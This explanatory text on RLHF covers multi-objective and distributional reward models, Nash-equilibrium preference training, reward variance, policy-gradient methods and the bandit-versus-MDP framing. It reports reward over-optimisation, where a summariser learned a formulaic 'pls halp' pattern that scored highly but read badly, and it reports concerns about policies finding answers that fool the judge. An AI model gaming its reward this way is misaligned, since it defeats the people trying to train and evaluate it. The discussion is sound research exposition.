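One alternative is to train a separate reward model for each quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot comparisons, in which labellers judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one model on each half and a third on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A model's jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which it scores the harmful answer above the safe one.

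The model trained on helpfulness had a jailbreak rate of 52.4%, and the one trained on harmlessness had a rate of 3.7%. However, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt only 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. The model trained on both was 68.2% accurate on helpfulness, but its jailbreak rate was 25.1%. With separate scores, a developer could set a minimum level of harmlessness and then rank the responses that meet it by helpfulness. This requires knowing which quality each labeller was judging, which often isn't recorded.

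Distributional preference learning works without the record. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response instead of a single score. The probability that a beats b is then

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the part of the logistic function. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 0.92. If both are 2, it falls to 0.64. The other version is categorical, with a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

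In both versions, the spread represents disagreement that would remain even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the share of the total variation in score that came from differences between responses rather than from spread within each response's distribution. With normal distributions, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the pooled data. The method had detected the conflict between the two instructions without information about which instruction each label followed.

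To account for the spread, they scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, this is μ − 2.33s. A response with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 gets −1.5, while a less controversial one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3 gets 0.3. The next table gives percentages for models trained on the pooled data.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
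|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Normal distribution | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Normal distribution, bottom 1% point | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical distribution | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical distribution, bottom 1% point | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Compared with the single score, the categorical version with the cautious score roughly halves the jailbreak rate but lowers accuracy by two points. Without the cautious rule, both versions that predict a distribution do worse on jailbreaks than the single score. The formula also treats the two responses' scores as independent draws, although one person judges both. The tests evaluate reward models on existing pairs of answers, so they don't show how a chatbot trained against the cautious score would behave.

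### Training towards a Nash equilibrium

A pairwise preference model, such as an A/B judge, can represent a cycle directly by assigning 60% to each of the preferences A over B, B over C, and C over A. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that a pairwise model reduces to the scalar Bradley-Terry model if its output always equals one response's score minus the other's.

When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, so Munos and colleagues turned the problem into a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player gains by changing only its own. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same policy, and no rival beats that policy more than half the time. In the 60% cycle, the equilibrium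 is to write A, B and C a third of the time each. A policy that always wrote A would lose to C 60% of the time.

One argument for an equilibrium policy is that it suits a divided population better than a policy that maximises a reward model's score. In one example, the preferences of three groups of people form a near-even cycle among three responses, and the reward model scores one response very slightly higher than the others. The score-maximising policy produces only that response, and a small change in the groups' sizes would make it switch to a different one. The equilibrium policy produces each response about a third of the time.

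The contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. If one group makes up 31.3% of people and the other two 34.3% each, the fitted scores are about 0.02, 0 and −0.02. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes all three responses equally often, the best policy has probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. Ordinary RLHF would also keep some variety here, although the variety would come from the penalty rather than the preferences.

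Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for both players as well. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty is mathematically useful because it gives the game exactly one equilibrium. Nash-MD, the algorithm Munos and colleagues propose, trains the policy against a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. If the computer could store a separate probability for every response, the distance from the equilibrium after T steps would be at most a constant divided by T + 1. This guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, for which they use an approximate version of the algorithm.

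They tested that version on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The table gives each policy's win rate against a policy trained with ordinary RLHF. The mixing weight is the reference model's share of the opponent, so 0 means the policy trains against itself.

| Mixing weight | Win rate against RLHF (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 51.9 |
| 0.375 | 56.1 |
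| 0.5 | 50.1 |
| 0.625 | 43.6 |
| 0.75 | 28.4 |
| 1 | 14.8 |

The best of several Nash policies wins about 60% of comparisons, but those with neighbouring settings are close to even. The RLHF policy also learned from a different model of preferences, which could account for some of the gap. Munos and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to show that either approach is superior. Giving the reference model a large share in the opponent clearly hurts, probably because RLHF already beat that model 99% of the time, and a policy that wins nearly every comparison has little left to learn from winning.

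Two 2026 papers use pairwise preferences in other ways. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* represents them as a weighted directed graph of responses and derives the target policy from a Markov chain on that graph. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* studies versions of the preference game with risk-averse players.

### When the comparison becomes a number

All of these alternatives still produce one number for each sampled response, because the update needs a single weight for it. Separate scores need a rule for combining them, and the distributional method uses one point of the distribution. In Nash-MD, the weight is the probability that the response beats the opponent's, minus one half, minus the KL term. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a 2023 theoretical result that also returns to ordinary numerical rewards, by reducing the search for the game's equilibrium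 to a problem with several learners.

The two methods differ in when and how the reduction happens. A scalar reward model fixes each response's score before the policy starts to learn, while in the Nash game a response's weight depends on what the opponent currently writes. In the 60% cycle, if the opponent writes B 80% of the time and the others 10% each, A wins 57% of the time and its average weight before the KL term is +0.07. If the opponent writes C 80% of the time instead, A wins 43% of the time and its weight is −0.07. This dependence lets training settle on a mixture, but it requires generating an extra response each time.

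### What training takes from the score

Methods also differ in how much of the score's information they use. Best-of-N selection samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. The KL-penalised objective depends on the differences between scores, relative to the penalty weight β. Group-normalised methods subtract the average score of several responses to the same prompt and divide by their standard deviation, which removes the zero point and the scale.

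| Change to the scores for a prompt | Best-of-N | KL-penalised objective | Group-normalised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 to all | Same choice | Same best policy | Same |
| Double all | Same choice | Different best policy | Same |
| Cube all | Same choice | Different best policy | Different |

For example, scores of 1, 2 and 4 become weights of −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34 after normalisation. Cubing the scores gives 1, 8 and 64, which keeps the order but changes the weights to −0.83, −0.58 and 1.41. Training would then discourage the middle response about twice as strongly.

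So the weak conditions for a ranking are enough for best-of-N. The other methods rely on distances between scores, which come from choice frequencies, so they have the same trouble with typos and dangerous errors. Normalising the scores within each prompt's group of responses also removes information that might have been useful. If the scores differ by 0.01 for one prompt and by 1 for another, both prompts end up with weights of the same size.

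### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Reward-model benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, which depends only on how the model ranks responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why an accurate model can still train a policy slowly. Ordinary policy-gradient training changes a sample's probability according to how far its score is from the average. If the likely responses score 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, the ranking may be perfect, but every score is so close to the average that the policy hardly changes.

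They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over responses that the policy writes to a prompt. They proved that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time by a factor of 10. Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 would raise the variance, but with a fixed β it would also weaken the KL penalty. The result applies to the KL-penalised objective without group normalisation. Group normalisation would increase the differences between the three nearly equal scores, but it would also magnify any errors in them.

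The policy in the main experiment was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgement, so the researchers knew the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own samples and other models' responses. They also made a flat version of the true reward, which kept its ranking but squeezed the scores together. All the reward functions had the same overall scale.

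| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's samples | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's samples | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Flat version of the true reward | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training against the flat version raised the true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training against an imperfect reward model even worked better than training against the true reward. The advantage didn't last, because the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect model and can then fall.

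After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with improvement in the true reward, while accuracy on the policy's samples had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy does harm, because there were only a handful of reward functions and the researchers built one of them to be accurate but have low variance.

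The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models, the best reward model varied with the language model. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise as much.

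### Optimising the score too far

Stiennon and colleagues measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against an imperfect score. They trained policies against an early reward model with different KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted that people would like them. Eventually, higher scores went with lower human preference.

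One of these over-optimised policies wrote nearly every summary to the same pattern. A person who wanted to learn gymnastics became a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby, and a tenant's landlord was described as postponing a fridge repair in the same way. The summaries also listed harmful effects, included abusively worded demands for change and often ended in "pls halp". The reward model had probably learned that a good summary of a Reddit post states the conflict, its consequences and the request for advice, and the pattern supplies all three whether or not the post contains them.

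The paper reports a KL divergence of 250 between its most extreme policy and the starting model. A typical summary from that policy is therefore more than 10¹⁰⁸ times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. The reward model was trained on comparisons of much more ordinary summaries, so its scores for text like this were extrapolations.

Over-optimisation can happen without reinforcement learning or a learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-N selection with ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with their reward models.

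Richer alternatives to a scalar don't clearly solve this either. A distribution over scores represents disagreement between judges, not uncertainty about unfamiliar text, so it might be narrow and high for "pls halp". Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly could avoid some exploitation of the reward, but a pairwise model is also a network trained on limited data. A separate coherence score might have caught these summaries if it was reliable on text so unlike its training data.

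Less extreme errors are harder to see. For example, a reward model's bias toward longer summaries can affect summaries that otherwise read normally. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher. It did 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, the figures were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people.

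## Turning a score into a weight update

In supervised training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. These rates of change make up the gradient. The program finds them by backpropagation, working backwards through the calculation from the loss to the weights. This works only if each step's output changes smoothly with its input, which isn't true of the step in RLHF where the model samples tokens.

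### Where the gradient stops

The policy's probabilities change smoothly with its weights, but the software then uses them to pick a token, so the score of the resulting response does not change smoothly with the weights. The reward model does not cause this problem, because it is a network, and a program can calculate how its score would respond to small changes in the embeddings, the vectors that represent a response's tokens.

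Suppose a policy can write only two responses, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes A if the number is below 0.7. If it draws 0.65, it would write A even if the probability of A were 0.69 or 0.71. The score would be the same in each case, so its rate of change with respect to the probability of A is zero. If that probability fell below 0.65, the text would switch to B and the score would jump. Backpropagation through this choice would return zero almost everywhere, however much better B is than A.

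*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) also places the break at sampling. The tutorial *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* places it at the human who scores the text, because nobody can calculate the derivative of a person's judgement. That is right when people score each response themselves, but once a reward model replaces them, only the break at sampling remains.

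### The policy gradient

The score of a single sample jumps, but the average score doesn't. The expected reward for a prompt is

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. If A has a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, J is 0.3. Raising B's probability to 0.31 raises J to 0.31. So J has a gradient with respect to the policy's weights:

∇J = Σ r(x, y) · ∇π(y | x)

Nobody can calculate this sum directly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Z: there are far too many responses. But the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so ∇π = π · ∇log π. Substituting this gives

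∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

The sum is now an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a trainer can estimate it from a few samples. For each sample, the training program finds the direction in which changing the weights would make the response more probable, and multiplies it by the reward. This doesn't require the derivative of the reward, so the reward could just as well come from a person or from a program that checks answers.

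Williams named this family of rules REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). He proved that their average update points in a direction that increases the expected reward, unless the gradient of expected reward is already zero. If all the weights share one learning rate, the average update is the gradient times that rate. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, by Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, describes the same approach more generally, with the policy represented by its own network, whose weights move along the gradient of expected reward.

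In the two-response example, suppose each response has its own logit. Raising the logit of a response with probability p increases that response's log-probability at a rate of 1 − p and decreases the other response's log-probability at a rate of p. Multiplying these rates by the rewards gives the following.

| Sampled response | Probability | Reward | Gradient on A's logit | Gradient on B's logit |
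|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0 × 0.3 = 0 | 0 × (−0.3) = 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 1 × (−0.7) = −0.7 | 1 × 0.7 = +0.7 |
| Average | | 0.3 | −0.21 | +0.21 |

The averages match the exact gradient. An update with a learning rate of 1 would lower A's logit by 0.21 and increase B's by the same amount, raising B's probability from 0.30 to 0.39.

A language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update multiplies each token's gradient by the same score and adds the results. Williams also derived this version, for a network that acts for several steps and receives one reward at the end. Most of his paper, though, concerns tasks in which the reward depends only on the latest input and output. The basic method was therefore designed for problems that end after one response, and people extended it to longer ones.

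### Subtracting a baseline

The estimate can be very noisy, and an arbitrary zero point makes the noise worse. Suppose a reward model gives A and B scores of 10 and 11 instead of 0 and 1. The exact gradient is the same, but a sample of A now gives an estimate of −3 for the gradient on B's logit, and a sample of B gives +7.7. These estimates still average 0.21, but their standard deviation is 4.9, so the trainer would need to average about 545 samples to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient.

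The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward and use

(r(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y | x)

The difference r − b is called the advantage. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled response. This is because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero, and b times that average is also zero.

With the original rewards and the baseline set to the expected reward of 0.3, a sample of A has an advantage of −0.3 and gives a gradient of +0.09 on B's logit. A sample of B has an advantage of 0.7 and gives +0.49. The average gradient is still 0.21, but its variance is about a third of what it was with no baseline. A failed sample now also contributes to the update, by making A less probable.

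Another baseline can work better than the expected reward. In this example, a baseline of 0.7 gives exactly 0.21 from either sample, which removes the noise entirely. Finding the best baseline for a large network would require measuring the gradient's size for many responses, so people usually use an estimate of the expected reward. Williams admitted that his analysis gave no grounds for choosing one baseline over another, although researchers generally believed that comparing each reward with an expected one helped. He suggested a running average of past rewards, among other options. That would be crude for a reward model whose scores may have a different offset on every prompt, but he also allowed the baseline to depend on the input.

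### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Razin and colleagues list three policy-gradient methods for this stage of RLHF: PPO, leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The methods differ mainly in how they get the baseline.

PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the text so far. RLOO samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each one a baseline equal to the average reward of the others. GRPO uses the group-normalised weights described earlier, so its average includes the response itself. The table gives the resulting weights for four responses to one prompt, assuming PPO's value network predicts a reward of 1.5.

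| Reward | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +3.5 | +4.00 | +1.60 |

The PPO column is simplified, because the value network makes a new prediction at every token. With four responses, each RLOO weight is 4/3 of the difference between the response's score and the group's average. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, its weights would differ from RLOO's only by a constant factor, which a change in the learning rate could cancel.

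PPO can learn from a single response per prompt, but it needs a value network, another large model whose predictions may be poor early in training. RLOO and GRPO drop the value network and instead generate a group of responses to each prompt. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, each has zero weight in the update and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

PPO also makes several updates from each batch, since generating text is slow. After the first update, the samples no longer come from the current policy. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. It also clips the ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30 when sampled, that sample stops increasing the probability once it reaches 0.36. GRPO uses the same clipping.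 RLOO in its simplest form makes one update per batch, so it needs neither the ratio nor the clipping.

The KL penalty is usually part of the reward. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) describes the traditional arrangement for PPO, which subtracts each token's KL penalty from its reward and adds the reward model's score to the last token's reward. If a three-token response has log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0 between policy and reference model, β is 0.1 and the score is 2, the three rewards are −0.05, +0.02 and 1.90. Unlike the reward in the derivation, the penalty depends on the weights being trained, but the extra term this creates is a multiple of the average of ∇log π, which is zero.

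### Rewards of 0 and 1

Suppose a program scores each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With no baseline, the wrong responses contribute nothing to the update, which is then the sum of ∇log π over the right ones. This is also the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on those responses, so sampling from a model, deleting the wrong answers and taking one supervised step on the rest is REINFORCE. Williams points out that with two actions his rule coincides with an older one, linear reward-inaction, which makes no change after a failure.

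The match is exact only with fresh samples, and it also depends on how many successes the trainer keeps. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, ten attempts at each will yield about nine successes on the first and one on the second. REINFORCE uses them in that proportion. A trainer who keeps one success per problem weights both problems equally. This raises the average logarithm of the success rate instead of the average success rate, which puts more emphasis on difficult problems.

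With rewards of −1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the successes now contribute nothing to the gradient, and the policy learns only by making its failures less probable. The average gradient is still the same. In the two-response example, sampling A gives +0.3 on B's logit and happens 70% of the time, so the average is again 0.21. With unlimited samples from the current policy, negative examples would therefore add nothing to an update that the positive ones didn't already provide.

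The baseline matters because real batches are small. If the baseline equals the success rate, each success has a weight of 1 minus that rate, and each failure has a weight equal to the negative of that rate.

| Success rate | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 |

With a baseline, the rarer outcome gets the larger weight. When a model is nearly always right, supervised training on its successes still gives full weight to whichever correct answers were sampled, even if that makes other correct answers less likely. A baseline reduces those weights to almost zero and gives the largest weight to the occasional mistake.

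A negative example doesn't show which response would be better. Suppose two wrong answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and the right one has 0.3. Lowering the logit of the more likely wrong answer until its probability is 0.5 raises the right answer to 0.375, but also raises the other wrong answer to 0.125. Negative examples are also riskier on old data. A log-probability has no lower limit, so repeated updates on the same bad response can keep lowering its log-probability long after the policy has stopped producing it. Fresh samples reduce this risk because a response that has become rare seldom comes up again.

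### Demonstrations, selection and filtered samples

Imitating human answers requires no score and no sampling. If a contractor writes B, supervised training gives a gradient of +0.7 on B's logit, the same as REINFORCE gives after sampling B with a reward of 1. A person can also write something the policy would almost never produce, which is most useful at the start. But writing a good answer usually takes longer than judging one. The training text also contains none of the policy's own mistakes, so the policy isn't trained to continue sensibly after one.

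Best-of-N selection uses the score when the model answers instead of during training. With N = 4, the chance of answering B rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. The weights stay the same, so no gradient has to pass through the sampling step. But every answer requires N samples, and selection can't make any response more than N times as probable as before. If the model writes a particular excellent answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will produce it at most once in 62,500.

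Fine-tuning on the best samples moves the computation for selection into training. For each prompt, the trainer draws several responses, keeps the one with the highest score, takes a supervised step on it and repeats. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) compares this kind of update with REINFORCE in iterated amplification, a proposal in which many copies of a model work together and a new model learns from the result. In the first kind of update, the trainer searches for the answer that the group of copies rates highest and raises its probability. In REINFORCE, the trainer samples an answer and multiplies ∇log π by the answer's rating.

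William_S argued that both versions, neither of which includes a KL penalty, would end at the highest-rated answer given unlimited computation and a perfect learner. With less computation, the search could be quicker if the model starts from good human examples, because it needs to explore less. REINFORCE could be quicker if those examples are poor or hard to reproduce exactly. These were informal expectations, not experimental results.

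In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that the search version wasn't really imitation, but a combination of random search and gradient steps that one could apply to any reward function. Wei Dai worried that long training with REINFORCE would eventually sample an answer that fooled the judge, and would then make that answer common. William_S agreed and thought the search version had the same problem. Stiennon's results support his point about search, since best-of-N selection alone was enough to over-optimise ROUGE.

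### Letting the gradient through

Another approach replaces the discrete choice with a smooth approximation. Drawing a token from a softmax is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. Gumbel-softmax keeps the noise but replaces the pick with another softmax, whose temperature controls how close the result is to a choice of a single token.

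Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so the logits can be −0.36 and −1.20, and the noise happens to be 0.2 and 0.8. The totals are −0.16 and −0.40. The softmax gives weights of 0.56 and 0.44 at a temperature of 1, and 0.92 and 0.08 at a temperature of 0.1. The reward model then receives the weighted average of the two tokens' embeddings. Since the weights change smoothly with the logits, backpropagation can run from the score to the policy.

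The average isn't the embedding of any token, and the reward model learned only from real text, so its score for a 56–44 mixture of "safe" and "dangerous" may be largely unrelated to its scores for either word. Lowering the temperature makes the mixture more like a real token, but it also makes the gradient close to zero for most draws and very large for a few.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* describes this trade-off in diffusion language models, which fill in many masked positions at once instead of writing from left to right. It criticises earlier methods for sacrificing either the reliability of the reward or the accuracy of the gradient. Scoring the real token but sending the gradient through the mixture creates a mismatch, which the paper measures as the distance between the two embeddings. If two tokens have embeddings of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and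 weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the mixture is 0.42 from the first token's embedding. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the distance falls to 0.014. The approximation is therefore most accurate where the model is almost certain which token to write.

When a policy writes from left to right, each token depends on the ones before it, so the mixtures would also have to go back into the policy, and the program would have to store the whole generation to backpropagate through it. The policy and reward model would also need matching vocabularies, or some way to translate between them.

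Even when the reward model's gradient is available, it may not be a good guide to individual words. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it during generation to propose tokens where the language model is uncertain. According to the paper, these token-level gradients can be noisy or inconsistent in meaning, and the method always takes the most probable proposal to keep the text coherent. The policy gradient avoids this problem because it uses only scores of text the model has actually generated. But its updates are noisier, because a score measures how good a sample was without showing how to improve it.

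### Goldberg's case against demonstrations alone

The equivalence with supervised training on successes raises the question of why developers don't just collect more good answers and imitate them. Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (April 2023) considers three arguments for reinforcement learning over learning from demonstrations. He uses "reinforcement learning" for any method that learns from an external score of the model's own answers.

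One argument for reinforcement learning is about diversity. A question usually has many good answers, but supervised training penalises every departure from the demonstrator's answer, even when the model's own phrasing may be equally good. Goldberg found this intuitive but not convincing, because supervised training works well in practice. A reader of his essay also asked whether a supervised loss on preferences would solve the same problem. DPO is such a loss, so the argument is at most a reason to learn from judgements rather than from single demonstrations.

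Goldberg took the second argument more seriously. Demonstrations show a model only what is right, whereas scoring can also show it that its own answer is wrong. In learning theory, a careless or hostile teacher who chooses all the examples can leave out the ones that would expose a mistaken hypothesis. A learner that can test its own hypotheses avoids this problem if the teacher answers truthfully. A reward model doesn't meet that condition. The policy that learned to write "pls halp" was also testing its own hypotheses, and the reward model kept giving it high scores for bad answers.

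The third argument, which Goldberg credits to a talk by OpenAI's John Schulman, concerns questions that the model must answer from memory. If the model has already learned the answer, training on a correct demonstration teaches it to use what it has learned. If it hasn't, training may make it memorise that one answer, which does little good, or teach it a general habit of inventing confident answers. The developer can't avoid this by selecting only questions the model can already answer, because nobody has a list of what it has learned. Goldberg argues that when training uses a score instead, invented answers will usually be wrong and score poorly, so in the long run the model learns to rely on its stored knowledge or to abstain.

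He concluded that if a developer copies a commercial model like GPT by training a smaller model on its answers, the two models probably know different facts. The smaller model would learn to make up answers to questions that only GPT could answer, and to say "I don't know" whenever GPT didn't know, even if it knew the answer itself.

The score discourages made-up answers only if a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. Answering then has the higher expected score if the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. If wrong answers also earn 0, guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Goldberg suggests a scheme with strong penalties for errors, but says that it is hard to get right. He also notes that a model that never writes "I don't know"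 can't be rewarded for it, so some supervised training has to come first.

The argument, which Goldberg calls provable, also requires a judge who can usually tell true answers from false ones. If the judge accepts 60% of invented answers as correct and c = 1, an invented answer earns 0.2 on average, more than an honest refusal. Human labellers with little time to check facts, and reward models trained on their choices, could easily be that lenient.

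Developers can also target demonstrations better than Goldberg allows. They can ask the model a question ten times, compare its answers with the reference answer, and use "I don't know" as the training target when most of the model's answers are wrong. This counts as reinforcement learning under Goldberg's definition because the target depends on a check of the model's own answers, but the training step is ordinary supervised learning and needs no policy gradient.

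Readers raised further doubts in the comments on the essay. One thought the argument made sense if fine-tuning changed only the network's last layers, but that changing every weight might add the missing knowledge, as the initial training on web text does. Another cited a chart in the InstructGPT paper in which the supervised models hallucinated less than the models trained with reinforcement learning. A third replied that the chart combines models of different sizes, and that the supervised model's advantage appears only at 175 billion parameters.

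InstructGPT's measure covered tasks such as summarisation, where the model should use only the text it has been given. Goldberg treats those tasks as a separate category, in which he thinks supervised training works very well. The chart is evidence against the broad claim that reinforcement learning reduces invention, but a proper test of his argument would need questions that the model has to answer from memory.

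### What makes it reinforcement learning

In the comments on William_S's post, Shah asked why anyone would use reinforcement learning when the only reward arrives immediately. Reinforcement learning usually involves working out which of many earlier actions deserve credit, and that problem seemed to be absent. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, replied that the algorithm still needs REINFORCE and a baseline because the model outputs one word at a time. He thought "RL" was the normal name for this, although one could call it a contextual bandit.

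Shah had already described REINFORCE as the standard method when one can't differentiate through the reward, which he thought was the case in nearly all reinforcement learning. The same discussion included a definition of reinforcement learning as optimising a function that one cannot differentiate. One cannot differentiate through a robot's environment, or through a person whose approval is the reward. Under this definition, a task that ends after one response is as much a reinforcement learning problem as a long game.

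Taken literally, the definition doesn't quite fit RLHF, because the reward model and the expected reward are both differentiable. The trainer just has no practical way to get an exact gradient through the sampled text. The definition also makes the label "reinforcement learning" depend on the method, since the same task would lose the label if Gumbel-softmax replaced REINFORCE.

*Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* proposes a much wider definition of reinforcement learning, which requires only that the algorithm receives its objective as numerical rewards. Supervised learning becomes a special case in which the information the algorithm receives doesn't depend on its behaviour, so it doesn't need to explore and can reuse its data. This gives a clearer boundary for language models. Training on a fixed set of human answers is supervised learning, but sampling new answers and training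 on the best ones isn't, even though the loss is the same, because the policy determines which answers get a score.

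## Is a response one action or a sequence of actions?

When a language model writes a 300-token summary, one can count the summary as a single action or as 300 actions. Counting it as one makes training a contextual bandit problem, in which the prompt is the situation and the score ends the episode. Counting each token makes training a Markov decision process (MDP), which Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define as follows:

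- The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.
- The action is the next token.
- The new state is the old one with the new token appended, and an end token finishes the episode.
- Every token earns zero except the last, which earns the score of the whole response.
- The policy should maximise the plain sum of these rewards.

The last point rules out discounting. In other reinforcement learning problems, trainers often multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 500-token response would get less than 1% of the credit the last one gets. Lambert says that almost all RLHF software sets γ to 1, because the score applies to the whole response and there is no reason to give early tokens less weight.

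*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) prefers the MDP description mainly because it allows a separate reward on each token. The paper also objects that the bandit description doesn't capture how a language model writes one token at a time, but the two descriptions allow exactly the same policies. Multiplying the token probabilities gives a distribution over responses, and any distribution over responses can be split back into token probabilities.

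### The two gradients are the same

In the bandit description, the policy gradient for a prompt is

E[R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)]

where R is the score. Since the log-probability is a sum over the response's tokens, this equals

E[R(x, y) · Σ ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

In an MDP, the policy gradient multiplies each action's term by the total reward that follows the action, Gₜ:

E[Σ Gₜ · ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

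Only the last token can have a nonzero reward and there is no discounting, so Gₜ equals R(x, y) at every position. Moving R(x, y) outside the sum gives the previous line. The two expressions are equal for each sampled response, not just on average.

*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) also derives the bandit gradient from the token-level MDP. It describes RLHF as a simplified version of the general reinforcement learning problem, and attributes a common misconception to the fact that the two objectives look the same when written out.

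The paper's derivation uses the fact that state transitions are deterministic, but the gradient formula doesn't need this. In a general MDP, the probability of an episode also includes a factor for the probability of each state transition. Those factors don't depend on the policy's weights, so they drop out of the gradient of the log-probability. A robot's policy gradient therefore has the same form as a chatbot's, so nobody can tell from the formula whether a task is sequential.

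### Penalties, baselines and length

The two descriptions suggest different calculations once the trainer adds anything to the plain gradient. The table shows this for the earlier three-token response, with log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0 between policy and reference model, a β of 0.1 and a score of 2. It gives the weight on each token before any baseline is subtracted.

| KL penalty | First token | Second token | Third token |
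|---|---|---|---|
| Summed over the whole response | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Summed from this token onwards | 1.87 | 1.92 | 1.90 |

In the first row, the whole response is one action, which is how RLOO usually works. PPO usually follows the second row, where each token is an action. A token can't change the penalties on the tokens before it, so leaving those penalties out of that token's return affects the noise in the update but not its average.

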